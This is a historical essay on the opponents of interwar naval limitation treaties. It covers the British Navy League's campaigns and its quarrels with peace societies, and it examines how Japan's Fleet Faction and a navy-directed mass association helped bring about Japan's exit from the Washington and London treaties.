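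The vote on the annual report was so close that Tritton proposed to count the proxies he held. After much protest, White withdrew his motion to reject the report. By then the league was nearly bankrupt. Tritton had taken personal responsibility for an overdraft of £645 and would not continue to do so. A committee member, Colonel Buchan, offered to guarantee £100 and asked nineteen others to do the same, but nobody did. The league had collected £436,024 since 1916 for the families of sailors, but it had committed that money to educating orphans. The committee agreed to stay on for a month while it looked for a solution.

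The Duke of Somerset had already resigned as president, and Tritton and Hopwood left office later that year. Redford (2011), in *Collective security and internal dissent*, finds that the revolt occupied the leaders that winter more than the treaty did, and sees the episode as part of "the collapse of British navalism", the popular movement for sea power. Thompson puts more weight on how quickly the league returned to its old policy. Both are right, because the league was no use to opponents of limitation when Britain accepted naval parity with the United States but had recovered by 1924.

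White had told the March meeting that members overseas still believed in the old policy. In Canada he was largely right. According to Mackenzie, Aemilius Jarvis, president of the Navy League of Canada, polled his council about the twelve points, and it refused almost unanimously to follow them. After the October statement, Jarvis issued a manifesto on disarmament without consulting the council. Mackenzie calls it "somewhat incoherent" and remarkable mainly for its hostility to the United States. Jarvis was rebuked for it, and the Canadian league lost the support of the *Manitoba Free Press*. His successor, Sam Harris, preferred "tact and courtesy" and said little in public about naval policy for the next twelve years. In 1935 Harris credited the Canadian government's conversion to rearmament to his "consistent yet respectful campaign". Mackenzie doubts that this campaign achieved much, because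 the public heard little of it.

### From Washington to Singapore

The new president in London, the Duke of Sutherland, and the new chairman, Sir Cyril Cobb, did not repudiate the treaty either. In a letter in the Nelson Evening Mail's *The Navy League* (1922), they wrote that they did not question the Washington agreements "in any way", though they also went back to the old motto, "Keep Watch". They were worried about food. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation at Washington, had told the Americans there that Britain never had more than seven weeks' supply, and Sutherland and Cobb expected submarines and aircraft to make imports even harder to protect than in the last war.

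The league did not turn against limitation as soon as it changed its leaders. But its emphasis on food supplies made conflict over later treaties likely, because cruisers were the main protection for merchant ships. The league could therefore accept a limit on battleships while opposing one on cruisers.

The league's first big campaign after the split was against the decision by Ramsay MacDonald's Labour government in 1924 to suspend work on the naval base at Singapore. Britain needed the base to keep a battle fleet in the Far East. The Washington restrictions on Pacific bases did not cover Singapore, so the league could defend the project without criticizing the treaty. It sent its branches and the newspapers a statement warning that a "disarmed British Empire" would tempt foreign rivals. Lord Curzon, Leo Amery and Winston Churchill spoke at its protest meeting, and Stanley Baldwin, the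 Conservative leader, wrote that he was "delighted" by the campaign.

The protest restored the league's standing with politicians on only one side. Cobb accused Labour ministers of lacking "a proper sense of Empire", and the Labour-supporting *Daily Herald* called the league a "band of fanatics". Sutherland, the league's president, was also president of the Air League and had just spent two years as a junior air minister. He told the Grand Council in 1924 that he could not do justice to both services. The league still described itself as above party, although his replacement, Lord Linlithgow, had been a junior Admiralty minister in the previous Conservative government.

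In 1927 the league supported Baldwin, by then prime minister, when he refused to give way on cruisers at Geneva. Its annual meeting that year welcomed any agreement that would reduce friction between nations, but also insisted on Britain's "inalienable right" to settle for itself how large a navy the empire needed. The welcome meant little, because a country that reserved this right could not accept a binding ceiling. Linlithgow suggested that people who wanted Britain to disarm in an armed world were either "imbecile" or in the pay of England's enemies. American patriotic societies were making much the same accusation against WILPF.

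In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, governments renounced war as an instrument of national policy but accepted no limits on weapons. The league's committee nevertheless ruled in private that there should be "no slackening nor alteration" of its own policy. In public it worried that the pact would encourage people to support naval cuts, and warned that treaties became "Scraps of Paper" once a nation decided on war. The phrase recalled the German chancellor's dismissal in 1914 of the treaty that guaranteed Belgian neutrality. Seven years before the pact, the league had called an international agreement the only alternative to naval competition, but it now doubted that such agreements could bind anybody.

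### Churchill's "good hearty kick"

The league began its campaign on the London conference politely. At a public meeting in January 1930, Lord Bridgeman, who had led the British delegation at Geneva, welcomed the chance to end competition in warship building as long as the navy could still protect the trade routes. During the conference the league sent leaflets to members of Parliament and arranged lectures around the country. Its meeting on 26 February attracted the most attention. Linlithgow moved a resolution against any further reduction in the navy and Churchill seconded it, according to *The British Navy*, a newspaper report of the event. The audience passed it unanimously. Churchill argued that Britain alone should decide its naval needs, "because our life depended on them".

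Churchill had encouragement from inside the government he was attacking. Thompson quotes a letter of 22 February in which Churchill told Balfour that the Foreign Office had informally told him a speech threatening ministers over any further concessions would be "extremely welcome". Churchill promised to give ministers "the support of a good hearty kick".

The message was probably a bargaining tactic, since British negotiators could resist foreign demands more easily if they could point to angry opposition at home. The only evidence is Churchill's account, and he may have been passing on one official's opinion. If the account is roughly right, the league's best-known protest against the negotiations served partly to help the British negotiators.

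Gilbert Murray, the chairman of the League of Nations Union, told the union's council that June that the "militarist party" was beaten. "They fight like a minority, they speak like a minority", he said. He was right about the treaty, which Britain had signed in April. Bridgeman protested in the House of Lords that the government had cut Britain's minimum number of cruisers from seventy to fifty, and asked on whose advice it had decided this was safe. The Spectator's *The Naval Treaty* (1930) answered that the admirals would not have accepted fifty cruisers on purely technical grounds, but had put the government's disarmament policy into the best technical form they could.

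### The league and the Admiralty

British admirals, like their American counterparts, could not easily campaign against their own government's policy, which is why several of them valued the league. David Beatty, the professional head of the navy from 1919 to 1927, thought it "wholly desirable" that some such society should exist, and Ernle Chatfield, then Fourth Sea Lord, said that without one "we should have to create one". By the early 1930s every admiral of the fleet, the navy's highest rank, had agreed to be an honorary vice-president. Philip Noel-Baker asked whether the Admiralty and the public were not bound to listen to a society with such backing.

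A vice-presidency is weak evidence of influence, however, because famous men lent their names to many causes. The League of Nations Union's *Annual Report 1920* (1921) also lists Beatty as a vice-president of that society, but the union did not speak for the navy as a result.

The league dealt privately with the Admiralty. In November 1930 its general secretary, Commander Denny, told his committee that the Admiralty would like the league to stress that Britain should build all the tonnage the London treaty allowed. The league then made this demand in its magazine, in national newspapers and in letters to members of Parliament. It might have done so without prompting, since the US Navy League had also called for its country to build up to its treaty limit.

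The league did not always follow the Admiralty. In 1935 Britain and Germany agreed that the German fleet could grow to 35 per cent of the size of the British one. The Admiralty liked the agreement because it steered Germany toward a small, conventional fleet that the Royal Navy could contain. The league's president attacked it in the House of Lords because it infringed the Treaty of Versailles and the government had not consulted France or Italy. He said that "naval security was far more important than naval limitation", although the agreement limited the navy of Britain's most likely enemy.

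### Lord Lloyd's presidency

Lord Lloyd succeeded Linlithgow as president of the Navy League in 1930. In his last address, Linlithgow had warned that "any jingoism", or any sign of being "cranky", would make the league useless. Lloyd was more combative. He was a former governor of Bombay and high commissioner in Egypt, and belonged to the right wing of the Conservative Party. Earlier presidents had left the daily work to others, but Lloyd seldom missed a committee meeting. He said that the League of Nations Union contained "many of the worst elements in our country", and debated disarmament with its leader, Lord Cecil (formerly Lord Robert Cecil), on BBC radio.

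Several of the league's leaders had links further to the right. Viscount Lymington, chairman from 1934 to 1936, belonged to the English Mistery, a royalist group that opposed democracy, and he had met Hitler in 1931. Lloyd joined the January Club, a discussion society close to Oswald Mosley's British Union of Fascists, and reportedly showed some willingness to join Mosley's party. Thompson cautions that people could attend such meetings, or even join such groups, without sharing fascist beliefs. Some of the league's leaders clearly admired the fascist regimes, but most worried chiefly about Britain's position as a world power, and most wanted to rearm.

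The league's right-wing position also made it enemies in the labour movement. In 1928 the Midlands council of the Independent Labour Party considered a resolution asking the Labour Party to expel anyone who belonged to "bellicose organisations" such as the Navy League and the Air League.

### The quarrel over "unilateral disarmament"

The dispute with the League of Nations Union began before Lloyd's presidency. In February 1928 the British Navy League and the Air League published a joint memorandum in *The Times* against "extremists" in the union who supposedly wanted Britain to disarm whether or not other countries did. The leagues had hoped the union would support the memorandum, but Cecil refused. He told P. R. C. Groves, the Air League's secretary general, that the leagues wanted to keep the navy and air force at full strength, while the union was trying to establish peace through international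 cooperation. He did not think the two aims necessarily conflicted, but he saw the leagues as "essentially national in their outlook".

Groves tried again in July, calling on the union's council to publicly repudiate unilateral disarmament. The union's acting chairman replied that it did not support such a policy and had already made this clear. The British Navy League repeated the charge in 1931, and the union's magazine, *Headway*, answered that the union "never does and never has" advocated disarming alone. The next month *Headway* printed a notice explaining that "disarmament" in its pages always meant reduction by international agreement.

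The union's record supports its denial. By 1935 it favoured an international air police force, which Noel-Baker, one of its leading figures, thought might have to bomb an aggressor's cities as a last resort. Pacifists could hardly have endorsed this. Cecil later complained that the right dismissed the union as "unpractical pacifism" while some on the left called its members warmongers.

The accusation lasted partly because the union did have some pacifist members. But the British Navy League also used "unilateral disarmament" to describe what British governments had done, regardless of what the union wanted. In 1936 the secretary of the league's branch in Kensington, Lily Yorke-Triscott, asked Cecil how the union had protested against the unilateral disarmament that had, in her view, weakened the armed forces. She was accusing the union of failing to object to the cuts, not of campaigning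 for them. Even this charge relied on the doubtful premise that Britain had disarmed unilaterally. Britain had accepted fewer cruisers as part of a treaty that also limited the American and Japanese fleets, and the historian David Edgerton, whom Thompson quotes, calls the idea of unilateral British disarmament "clearly untenable".

The league lost one of its audiences because of the quarrel. Women's Institutes were local clubs, mostly in the countryside, that avoided party politics and religious disputes. They were a natural place for the league to speak, since lecturing was an important part of its work and its women members often did more of it than the men. In 1934 the executive committee of the institutes' national federation decided to stop inviting the league's lecturers because some had attacked "the League of Nations and Pacifism".

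Lloyd went to see Lady Denman, the federation's president, and later its committee, and accused the federation of being pacifist. Denman replied that members could hold meetings for militarism or pacifism independently, but an institute was no place to attack pacifism, because most members believed it was morally wrong to "resist by force". She was probably exaggerating, since few British people were strict pacifists. At least one of the league's talks had been well received. After hearing it, the Somerset federation said that "pacifist" could be a noble title but could also mean "an obstinate and foolish idealism". The national committee still kept the ban and told Lloyd that the institutes did not exist to provide a platform for "propagandistic societies".

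In Britain, advocates of a big navy lost a place to speak, and the federation told them why. In the United States, by contrast, the Daughters of the American Revolution and the American Legion had pressed clubs to turn away peace campaigners.

### The last campaigns, 1932–36

The World Disarmament Conference, which opened at Geneva in February 1932 with delegates from fifty-nine countries, covered armies and air forces as well as navies. The British Navy League was one of the few British organizations to campaign against it, and the historian Patrick Kyba describes the pressure from such groups as "slight". The league said its policy was self-preservation, not "swank and swagger". With Britain in the Depression, it also promised that naval orders would reopen derelict shipyards and give skilled men work.

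In its New Year message for 1933, the league complained that treaties had "fettered and bound" the country and taken away a right it had exercised "since the days of the Saxon Kings". This was hard to reconcile with the league's demand for all the tonnage the treaties allowed. The league most likely wanted everything the London treaty allowed until the end of 1936, and no limits after that.

The conference broke down mainly because France wanted security and Germany wanted military equality, and the league had no influence over either. Noel-Baker still thought the league's campaign had some importance, because it gave ministers who disliked disarmament "the illusion of public support". In June 1934, Baldwin warned the Cabinet how the league might react to naval cuts.

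The league made its largest effort before and during the second London conference, which opened in December 1935. It appealed in *The Times* for an end to "this dangerous reduction of our Navy", issued a pamphlet called *Watch the Naval Conference*, and held more lectures and meetings with help from Lady Houston's gift. Lloyd told his committee that the campaign should not "embarrass our representatives at the Conference". The league's approach had changed considerably since 1930, when Churchill had promised the government a kick, but now a Conservative-dominated government was in office and preparing to rearm.

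The league also knew that it had little left to fight. Early in 1936 Rear-Admiral Henry Thursfield, a member who was naval correspondent of *The Times*, assured the committee that further limits were unlikely and that the Admiralty was "alive" to the danger of them. Lloyd advised restraint until the government had published its defence plans. The league was satisfied with the plans when they appeared in March, the same month as a treaty that set no ceiling on the size of fleets.

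In its annual report for 1936, the league claimed to have been "a principal factor" in the country's change of mind. This is hard to accept because, according to the league's own minutes, before the plans appeared Thursfield had told the committee that the Admiralty was already guarding against new limits. Thompson concludes that the league could not claim to have directly influenced any specific government decision on disarmament.

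## Who campaigned against the naval treaties in Japan, and how did they prevail?

In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and thirteen months later its delegates walked out of the second London conference. Japanese opponents of naval limitation had wanted this outcome and helped bring it about, whereas the British Navy League could not show that it had changed any decision. The most influential Japanese opponents were serving admirals. They and their allies lost the fight over the London treaty in 1930, in which Japan's own navy league played little part. The league became a mass organization later, because the navy decided to make it one.

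### The opponents

Journalists, retired naval men, businessmen, officials and members of the House of Peers founded the Navy Association (Kaigun Kyōkai) in 1917 to press for the fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. They modelled it on the Western navy leagues. Tsuchida (2006), in *The Propaganda of the Navy in the 1930s*, finds that they first meant it to be a mass movement, but gave up the idea because the government already looked likely to approve the ships and the naval authorities feared that they could not control a very large society. After the Washington conference the association had no building programme to campaign for, so it arranged visits to warships and naval ports instead. It had 9,456 members in 1931.

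Retired naval officers had their own club, the Yūshūkai, which published a magazine. It could supply expert speakers but had no popular following.

The Imperial Military Reservists' Association was far larger, and in practice it belonged to the army. The army created it in 1910 for men who had finished their service. The navy joined in 1914, but former soldiers greatly outnumbered former sailors because the army conscripted its soldiers and stationed them all over the country, while the navy relied mainly on volunteers and a few ports. From 1931 the army used the reservists to spread its views on national defence. This helped the navy's campaign by changing the political climate, although warship tonnage was never the army's main concern.

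Right-wing societies attacked the treaties for their own reasons, not on the navy's orders. They cared less about cruisers than about the emperor's authority, which they accused the cabinet of insulting. The opposition party, the Seiyūkai, joined the attack because an unpopular treaty might bring down the government of its rival, the Minseitō. The Seiyūkai could hardly have objected to naval limitation on principle, since a Seiyūkai government had taken Japan into the Washington conference in 1921.

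The Fleet Faction, a group of officers around Admiral Katō Kanji, was at the centre of the campaign. Katō became chief of the Naval General Staff, which planned operations and advised the emperor on them, in 1929. The Navy Ministry handled budgets and administration, and officers of the opposing Treaty Faction held most of its senior posts. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) describes how opposition to limitation grew throughout the 1920s, especially in the general staff, even though the decade of conferences appeared tranquil.

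### Katō Kanji and the lesson of Washington

The quarrel is usually traced to two unrelated men named Katō. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, led the Japanese delegation at Washington and accepted 60 per cent of American strength in capital ships. Katō Kanji, his chief naval adviser, had wanted 70 per cent. Koike, in *Conditions within the Navy before and after the Washington Naval Conference*, questions whether their dispute began the later split. This doubt has some merit, because Katō Kanji's following took years to form. Katō Tomosaburō's early death, in August 1923, made that following much easier to build, because no later navy minister had the same authority over the service.

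Limitation also damaged careers. In 1922 the Naval Academy admitted fewer than a fifth as many cadets as the year before. Asada's *From Washington to London* (1994) points out that three of the officers involved in the murder of a prime minister in 1932 came from the classes most affected by these cuts.

Katō Kanji believed that he had lost at Washington partly because he lacked support at home. In 1923 a navy committee preparing for the next conference reached the same conclusion and recommended explaining Japan's position to the public in advance to unify opinion behind the delegates. But for most of the decade the navy left public argument to others. *Return to great power competition* (2022) describes a "proxy debate" in which journalists and commentators with good naval connections presented the two factions' views.

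### The 70 per cent demand

By 1929 the Treaty Faction also wanted 70 per cent in the smaller, auxiliary warships. In 1928 a committee made up largely of supporters of limitation had reported that the Washington treaty was on the whole good for Japan, which could not win a building race against the United States, but that 70 per cent in auxiliary ships was essential to national defence. The factions therefore began the London negotiations with the same demand, and differed over what to do if they could not get it.

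The cabinet of Hamaguchi Osachi adopted the demand on 26 November 1929. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* lists the demand's three parts: 70 per cent of the American total in auxiliary ships, 70 per cent in large cruisers, and Japan's existing 78,000 tons of submarines. Katō publicly promoted these figures as the least that Japan could safely accept. This made negotiating difficult for Wakatsuki Reijirō, the former prime minister who led the delegation, because any compromise would now look like a defeat.

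Katō went further in private. In February 1930 he wrote to Admiral Abo Kiyokazu, the senior naval adviser in London, asking him to send home more telegrams about "Anglo-American oppression", which he said would stir up the public and force the government to take a harder line. The US Navy League and the British Navy League had also tried to put pressure on ministers, but they were private societies. Katō was the emperor's chief adviser on naval operations, and he was trying to provoke a public outcry against his own government's negotiations.

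Katō's objections went beyond tonnage. Kawada (2004), in *Hamaguchi Osachi and the London Naval Treaty of 1930*, argues that historians have overstated the contrast between Prime Minister Hamaguchi's concern for the budget and Katō's concern for defence. The two men also disagreed about Japan's future. Hamaguchi wanted Japan to be a leading member of an international community alongside the United States and Britain. Katō thought that American ambitions in China would lead to a confrontation unless the Japanese navy was strong enough to deter it. If he was right about China, a treaty that improved relations for a few years was of little use.

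### The cabinet accepts a compromise

On 13 March 1930 the American senator David Reed and Matsudaira Tsuneo, the Japanese ambassador in London, reached the compromise that became the basis of the treaty. Japan would get almost 70 per cent overall, but only 60 per cent in large cruisers and about a third less submarine tonnage than the cabinet had demanded.

Wakatsuki told Tokyo the same day that he could not get better terms. On 14 March Takarabe Takeshi, the navy minister and a fellow delegate, reluctantly joined in a telegram asking the government to accept, but later that month he sent his own telegram urging it to hold out even if the conference failed. Katō compared the offer to a pie crust without the filling. He had a serious military argument about submarines, which were central to the plan for wearing down the American fleet. The compromise allowed Japan as much submarine tonnage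 as the United States, but the planners needed a certain number of boats no matter how many the Americans had, because submarines were not supposed to fight other submarines.

Hamaguchi had decided to accept. He told the vice-minister of the navy, Yamanashi Katsunoshin, that he would not risk a breakdown even if he lost his office or his life as a result. On 27 March Emperor Hirohito encouraged him to conclude the treaty quickly in the interest of world peace. Admiral Okada Keisuke, who came from the same province as Katō and could talk to both sides, tried to stop the dispute from becoming an open break.

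The cabinet approved the terms on 1 April. Hamaguchi was acting as navy minister while Takarabe was in London, so he could cast the navy's vote in favour. Yamanashi attended and stated the navy's objections but had no vote. There was a precedent in 1921, when the prime minister stood in for Katō Tomosaburō, who supported the terms he brought home. In 1930, however, the chief of the naval staff opposed the terms.

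Katō asked to see the emperor before the instructions went out. The grand chamberlain, Suzuki Kantarō, an admiral who sympathized with the treaty, delayed the audience until 2 April, after the instructions had gone out. The National Diet Library notes that Katō was thought to have accepted the compromise at one point, which may explain why ministers did not expect such a long fight. The delegates signed the treaty on 22 April.

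### The right of supreme command

Katō's supporters now had a constitutional argument, which proved more powerful than the naval one. The 1889 constitution gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy in one article and the power to set their peacetime strength in another. By custom the general staffs advised him on command, and their chiefs could report to him without going through the cabinet. It was less clear who should advise him on the size of the fleet.

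Hamaguchi's defenders, such as the constitutional lawyer Minobe Tatsukichi, held that the size of the fleet was a matter for ministers, like the budget. Hamaguchi's opponents answered that an admiral could not command a fleet that was too small for its task, so the cabinet needed the general staff's agreement. They said the cabinet had usurped the right of supreme command by overriding Katō. The cabinet had the stronger legal case, since it was responsible for treaties and for paying for ships. But governments had consulted the services on such questions before, and how much weight their advice should carry was open to argument.

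The charge that politicians had defied the emperor widened the opposition to the treaty, because it could anger the many people who could not judge whether Japan needed twelve large cruisers or fourteen. Protesters were campaigning against the conference by 18 April, the date of a photograph that the National Diet Library reproduces, and right-wing societies kept up the attack through the summer. The emperor himself had wanted the treaty, but these campaigners did not know this or did not wish to believe it.

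When the Diet met in late April, Inukai Tsuyoshi, the leader of the Seiyūkai, and his colleague Hatoyama Ichirō took up the charge. The argument was dangerous for party politicians because it would apply equally to the next Seiyūkai cabinet. Hamaguchi refused to debate the constitution. He said that the cabinet had taken the military's views into account and accepted responsibility for the country's defence. His party had a large majority, and the attack failed. A cable in the Taranaki Daily News' *Japan and Naval Pact* (1930) called Hamaguchi's action the most important step yet in breaking the army and navy's political domination. Katō resigned as chief of staff in June.

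### The Privy Council and the price of ratification

The treaty still had to pass two unelected bodies. On 23 July, before ratification, the Supreme Military Council, made up of senior officers, advised the emperor that the treaty left gaps in Japan's defences and that the navy opposed keeping it in force after 1936.

The Privy Council, a body of elder advisers who examined treaties for the emperor, was also hostile. Its members questioned Takarabe at length about the right of supreme command and asked to see the officers' confidential advice, which Hamaguchi refused to provide. In September its examining committee gave way and recommended approval. The full council and the cabinet agreed on 1 October, and the emperor gave his sanction at once, according to *Katō's final years*. The National Diet Library dates the ratification to 2 October.

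The navy wanted money to compensate for its defeat over the treaty. The cabinet had promised to make good the treaty's supposed defects, "economic and other circumstances permitting", and the navy asked for 500 million yen to do so. The government wanted to cut about 125 million from this, and the navy refused to go below 378 million. On 22 October Kobayashi Seizō, the new vice-minister, complained that with such an allocation the navy could "move neither hand nor foot". The two sides were probably closer than this suggests, and they soon compromised. The Minseitō had wanted a treaty partly to save money, but much of the saving went on ships and aircraft that the treaty did not forbid.

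### What did the public want in 1930?

Most of the evidence suggests that the public supported Hamaguchi. The National Diet Library says that public opinion and Saionji Kinmochi, the last surviving elder statesman, helped him overcome his opponents. Most major newspapers backed the treaty, and the cable in the Taranaki Daily News reported that influential progressives across the country supported him. In September another cable, in the Auckland Star's *Ratification* (1930), reported "jubilation throughout the Empire" at the coming ratification and anger among all classes at the privy councillors' methods. Official sources had assured the correspondent that the treaty would be ratified, and they may also have influenced the report of jubilation.

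In the general election of 20 February 1930, the governing Minseitō, which stood for economy and cooperation with the Western powers, won 273 of the 466 seats in the lower house to the Seiyūkai's 174. The result shows that a government could negotiate on arms and still win easily, and it gave Hamaguchi the votes he needed in the Diet. It does not show that voters approved of 60 per cent in large cruisers, because the election took place three weeks before the compromise, when the government was still demanding 70 per cent and the parties had no treaty to disagree about. Voters were also choosing between economic policies.

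Katō's first public campaign had therefore failed, and the navy thought so too. Tsuchida traces the navy's later propaganda to this failure and to the army's success the following year.

### Murder and Manchuria

On 14 November 1930 a member of a right-wing society shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo station. He survived for nine months but could no longer govern effectively. Shidehara Kijūrō, the foreign minister and the main advocate of cooperation with the West, took his place in the Diet. In February 1931 Shidehara tried to close a debate by saying that the emperor's ratification proved the treaty did not endanger Japan's defences. The newspaper report *London Naval Treaty* describes the "frenzied scenes" that followed. The opposition accused him of hiding behind the throne, although it had itself used the emperor's authority against the cabinet throughout the previous year.

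In September 1931 army officers staged an explosion on a railway in Manchuria and used it as a pretext to conquer the region. The cabinet could not stop them, and the conquest was popular. The League of Nations refused to recognize the state that Japan set up there, and in 1933 Japan announced that it would leave. Cooperation with Britain and the United States had been the strongest argument for the naval treaties, but it was now much less convincing. Japan also abandoned Hamaguchi's policy of saving money on arms.

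Inukai became prime minister that December. On 15 May 1932 young naval officers and army cadets broke into his official residence and shot him dead. Inukai had helped spread the charge that civilian politicians had usurped the right of supreme command, and some of his killers cited the London treaty among their grievances. His successor was an admiral, and no party leader became prime minister again until after the Second World War.

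During the killers' trials in 1933, newspapers printed their speeches at length, and supporters sent petitions for clemency with hundreds of thousands of signatures. The naval court sentenced the two leading officers to fifteen years in prison, although the prosecutor had asked for the death penalty. Patriotic groups organized many of the petitions, and people could sign out of pity for poor villages or dislike of corrupt politicians without having a view on the treaties. Even so, the public sympathy and the prison sentences must have alarmed anyone thinking of defending the treaties, who could expect little protection from other assassins.

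Meanwhile the Fleet Faction took over the navy. Prince Fushimi, who was close to Katō's group, became chief of the Naval General Staff in 1932, and ministers found it awkward to oppose a member of the imperial family. New regulations the next year gave the staff more power over the size of the fleet. Ōsumi Mineo, navy minister from 1933, then forced the Treaty Faction's leading officers, including Yamanashi, into retirement. Suetsugu Nobumasa, Katō's closest ally, took command of the Combined Fleet. *The "Ōsumi Appointments" Reconsidered* adds that the retirements left the navy short of experienced administrators. They also left the cabinet without admirals who could tell it that the staff's demands were excessive, as Yamanashi and Okada could in 1930.

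### How the navy built a mass movement

After the invasion of Manchuria, the navy wanted an equivalent of the army's reservists. It chose the Navy Association, which had only thirteen branches and four smaller local committees. In November 1931 the association held its first meeting of branch heads, which it had previously been unable to afford. Vice-Minister Kobayashi gave them lunch and a talk on naval policy. Tsuchida thinks the navy probably paid for the meeting too.

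The association then broke its rule against having a naval man as president by electing Admiral Saitō Makoto, a former governor-general of Korea. He was a surprising choice for a group about to attack the treaties. The National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions favoring / opposing the conclusion of the London Naval Treaty* places him on the treaty's side, and at Geneva in 1927 he had been willing to accept 65 per cent in cruisers and destroyers, but Ōsumi, then vice-minister, had overruled him. But Saitō was famous, and within two months he also became prime minister, after Inukai was murdered, and kept both posts. One of the association's officers later recalled that hardly anybody had heard of it before, and that people now besieged it with requests for its support.

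In October 1932 the association asked the governor of each prefecture to head a local branch, with the official in charge of education as his deputy. By the end of the year it had done this in every prefecture except Okinawa. Its council included the head of the Home Ministry's police bureau, which censored the press. It also created a class of membership that cost one yen a year. Previously, the cheapest membership had cost either three yen a year for twenty years or fifty yen at once.

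The navy enlarged its own propaganda office that October and planned how to use the civilian societies. In instructions of May 1933, the Navy Ministry promised the association speakers and material for its magazine, which was aimed at readers with a middle-school education. Retired officers from the Yūshūkai were to fill as many of the association's leading posts as possible, and the club was to train them. The ministry would direct both groups, using the association to reach the public and the Yūshūkai for its expertise. *Return to great power competition* finds that the navy's publicity office also began producing large numbers of booklets and pamphlets in mid-1933. It judges them remarkably complete and an accurate guide to what officers thought, so the campaign did not depend mainly on hiding the navy's aims.

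Money followed. The Navy Ministry gave the association 25,000 yen in September 1933, when its original budget for the whole year was 27,500, and the same amount again a year later. Spending on propaganda reached 41,678 yen in 1934–35. The association's own figures show how quickly it grew:

| Fiscal year | Members at end of year | Lectures and discussion meetings | Total audience | Pamphlets distributed |
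|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932–33 | 10,718 | – | – | – |
| 1933–34 | 32,059 | 352 | over 250,000 | 65,500 |
| 1934–35 | 75,816 | 1,054 | over 600,000 | 66,100 |
| 1935–36 | 161,006 | 684 | over 420,000 | 29,000 |
| 1936–37 | 180,716 | 573 | 416,000 | 3,300 |

### The "crisis of 1935–36"

The campaign's main theme was that Japan would face a national emergency in 1935 and 1936. Ōsumi explained to the prefectural governors in April 1933 that Japan's departure from the League of Nations would take effect in 1935, that the next naval conference would meet that year, and that the Washington treaty could expire in 1936. He asked the governors to help the Navy Association make the public understand the navy's position.

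These dates were real, but they were not a foreign threat. Japan had chosen to leave the League of Nations, and the expiry of the treaties was dangerous mainly if Japan refused to renew them. The campaign used the results of Japan's own policy to argue for continuing it.

In July 1933 the association's magazine blamed Japan's past "failure" to win equality chiefly on public indifference and called for a great national movement. In 1930 the navy had asked for 70 per cent, and people had to follow an argument about fleets crossing the Pacific to understand why. By 1933 it wanted equality with Britain and the United States, which was much simpler to explain and appealed to national pride.

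Admiral Okada, who had helped to get the London treaty accepted, became prime minister in July 1934. On 7 September his cabinet adopted most of what the navy wanted: a common upper limit, cuts in "offensive" ships and an end to the Washington treaty by the close of the year. It instructed the delegates to tell Britain and the United States that these proposals answered the "fervent demand" of the Japanese people. Tsuchida shows that the navy could use public opinion to justify refusing a compromise, while the Foreign Ministry could use it to suggest that ministers still believed in cooperation but had no choice.

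The government was working to produce the public opinion it cited. That month the foreign, navy and army ministries formed a joint committee to guide public opinion on the talks. On 15 October the Navy Association passed a resolution that closely followed the official position. The association cabled the text to Rear-Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, one of the delegates, and sent English translations to the navy leagues in the United States, Britain, France and Italy. On 29 December, after the preliminary talks had adjourned without agreement, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. When Yamamoto returned, he thanked the association for guiding opinion in support of the delegation.

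The association prepared even more carefully for the full conference in December 1935. It sent its branch heads secret guidance and gave speakers confidential notes on each country's position. Speakers were to put the notes into their own words, which Tsuchida explains as a way to avoid leaving evidence of central direction. Branches were to reply promptly if a local newspaper printed anything harmful to Japan's case. Even after two years of lectures, the association complained in the guidance that people were growing used to the national emergency and losing their sense of urgency.

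### The weakness of the peace side

Japan did have independent advocates of limitation. Fanning credits the politician Ozaki Yukio, who campaigned in the press and the Diet in 1921, with persuading more of his colleagues to support talks with the United States. Mizuno Hironori, a retired naval captain, was another advocate. He had written a best-selling book about the war with Russia, but two journeys to Europe during and after the First World War turned him against war. Toba's *Captain Hironori Mizuno, Japanese Navy* describes him as a leading military commentator of the 1920s who wrote for peace and disarmament in the major magazines and did not change his views in the 1930s. American leaflets dropped on Japan late in the Pacific war quoted an article he wrote in 1925.

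Neither man had a large organization behind him. Iwamoto, in *The League of Nations Association of Japan*, calls the association the country's largest peace movement before the war, with many well-known members. Earlier historians criticized it for failing to oppose the invasion of Manchuria. Iwamoto thinks this criticism has led people to overlook the association's efforts to preserve international cooperation in the 1930s. During that decade it also absorbed part of the Institute of Pacific Relations, another internationalist body.

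The League of Nations Association, a peace society, relied on the Foreign Ministry, which made its failure hard to avoid. The Navy Association also depended on the state, but the Foreign Ministry was losing influence over policy. When the ministry began to defend the conquest of Manchuria, and then the demand for naval equality, the League of Nations Association could oppose official policy only by turning against people who had helped to fund the association.

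### Persuasion or force?

The historian Stephen Pelz, whom Tsuchida cites, called the navy's propaganda the decisive factor in ending the treaties. Tsuchida largely agrees, arguing that the campaign united opinion behind a hard line and made the government less and less able to resist. The campaign certainly reached many people, and it probably made a renewed compromise look politically impossible by late 1934.

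However, the dates do not fit well with propaganda as the main cause. The navy had opposed renewal since July 1930, when the public and most newspapers disagreed with it. Ōsumi removed many of the treaties' defenders in 1933 and 1934, before the association's busiest year. The association had fewer than 76,000 members when the cabinet decided to end the Washington treaty, and most of its later members joined after Japan had given notice. Even if nobody went twice, its lectures in 1934–35 reached less than one per cent of the population. Many Japanese had also resented the lower ratio long before the navy organized them, so some of the opinion the navy claimed to have created already existed.

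The services' constitutional position probably mattered more. Only a senior naval officer could be navy minister, so the navy could bring down a cabinet by refusing to supply a minister, and its chief of staff had direct access to the emperor. The navy had much the same powers in 1930, when the treaty passed, but Hamaguchi succeeded because the navy was divided and its ministry was willing to carry out a decision that the general staff disliked. By 1934 the Fleet Faction controlled both the ministry and the general staff, and Okada had no comparable group of admirals to rely on.

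The effect of violence is harder to measure. The assassinations of Hamaguchi and Inukai removed two elected prime ministers and helped to end party government, but they did not change the navy's policy, which was already hostile to the treaties. Saitō and Okada, who led the next two cabinets, had both supported limitation in 1930, yet neither tried to save it. They may have changed their minds or decided that the fight was hopeless, but both knew that Hamaguchi had been shot after winning the fight for limitation in 1930.

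Censorship and intimidation then made it risky to argue the other side's case. In 1935 the government banned three of Minobe's books after nationalists attacked his view of the emperor's constitutional position. The reservists were among his loudest critics. His legal theory had supported the cabinet's right to decide the size of the fleet in 1930, and a scholar who repeated it in 1935 could lose his career. The "fervent demand" that Japan's delegates reported to London is therefore poor evidence of what people would have thought after a free debate.

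## How evenly matched were the two sides?

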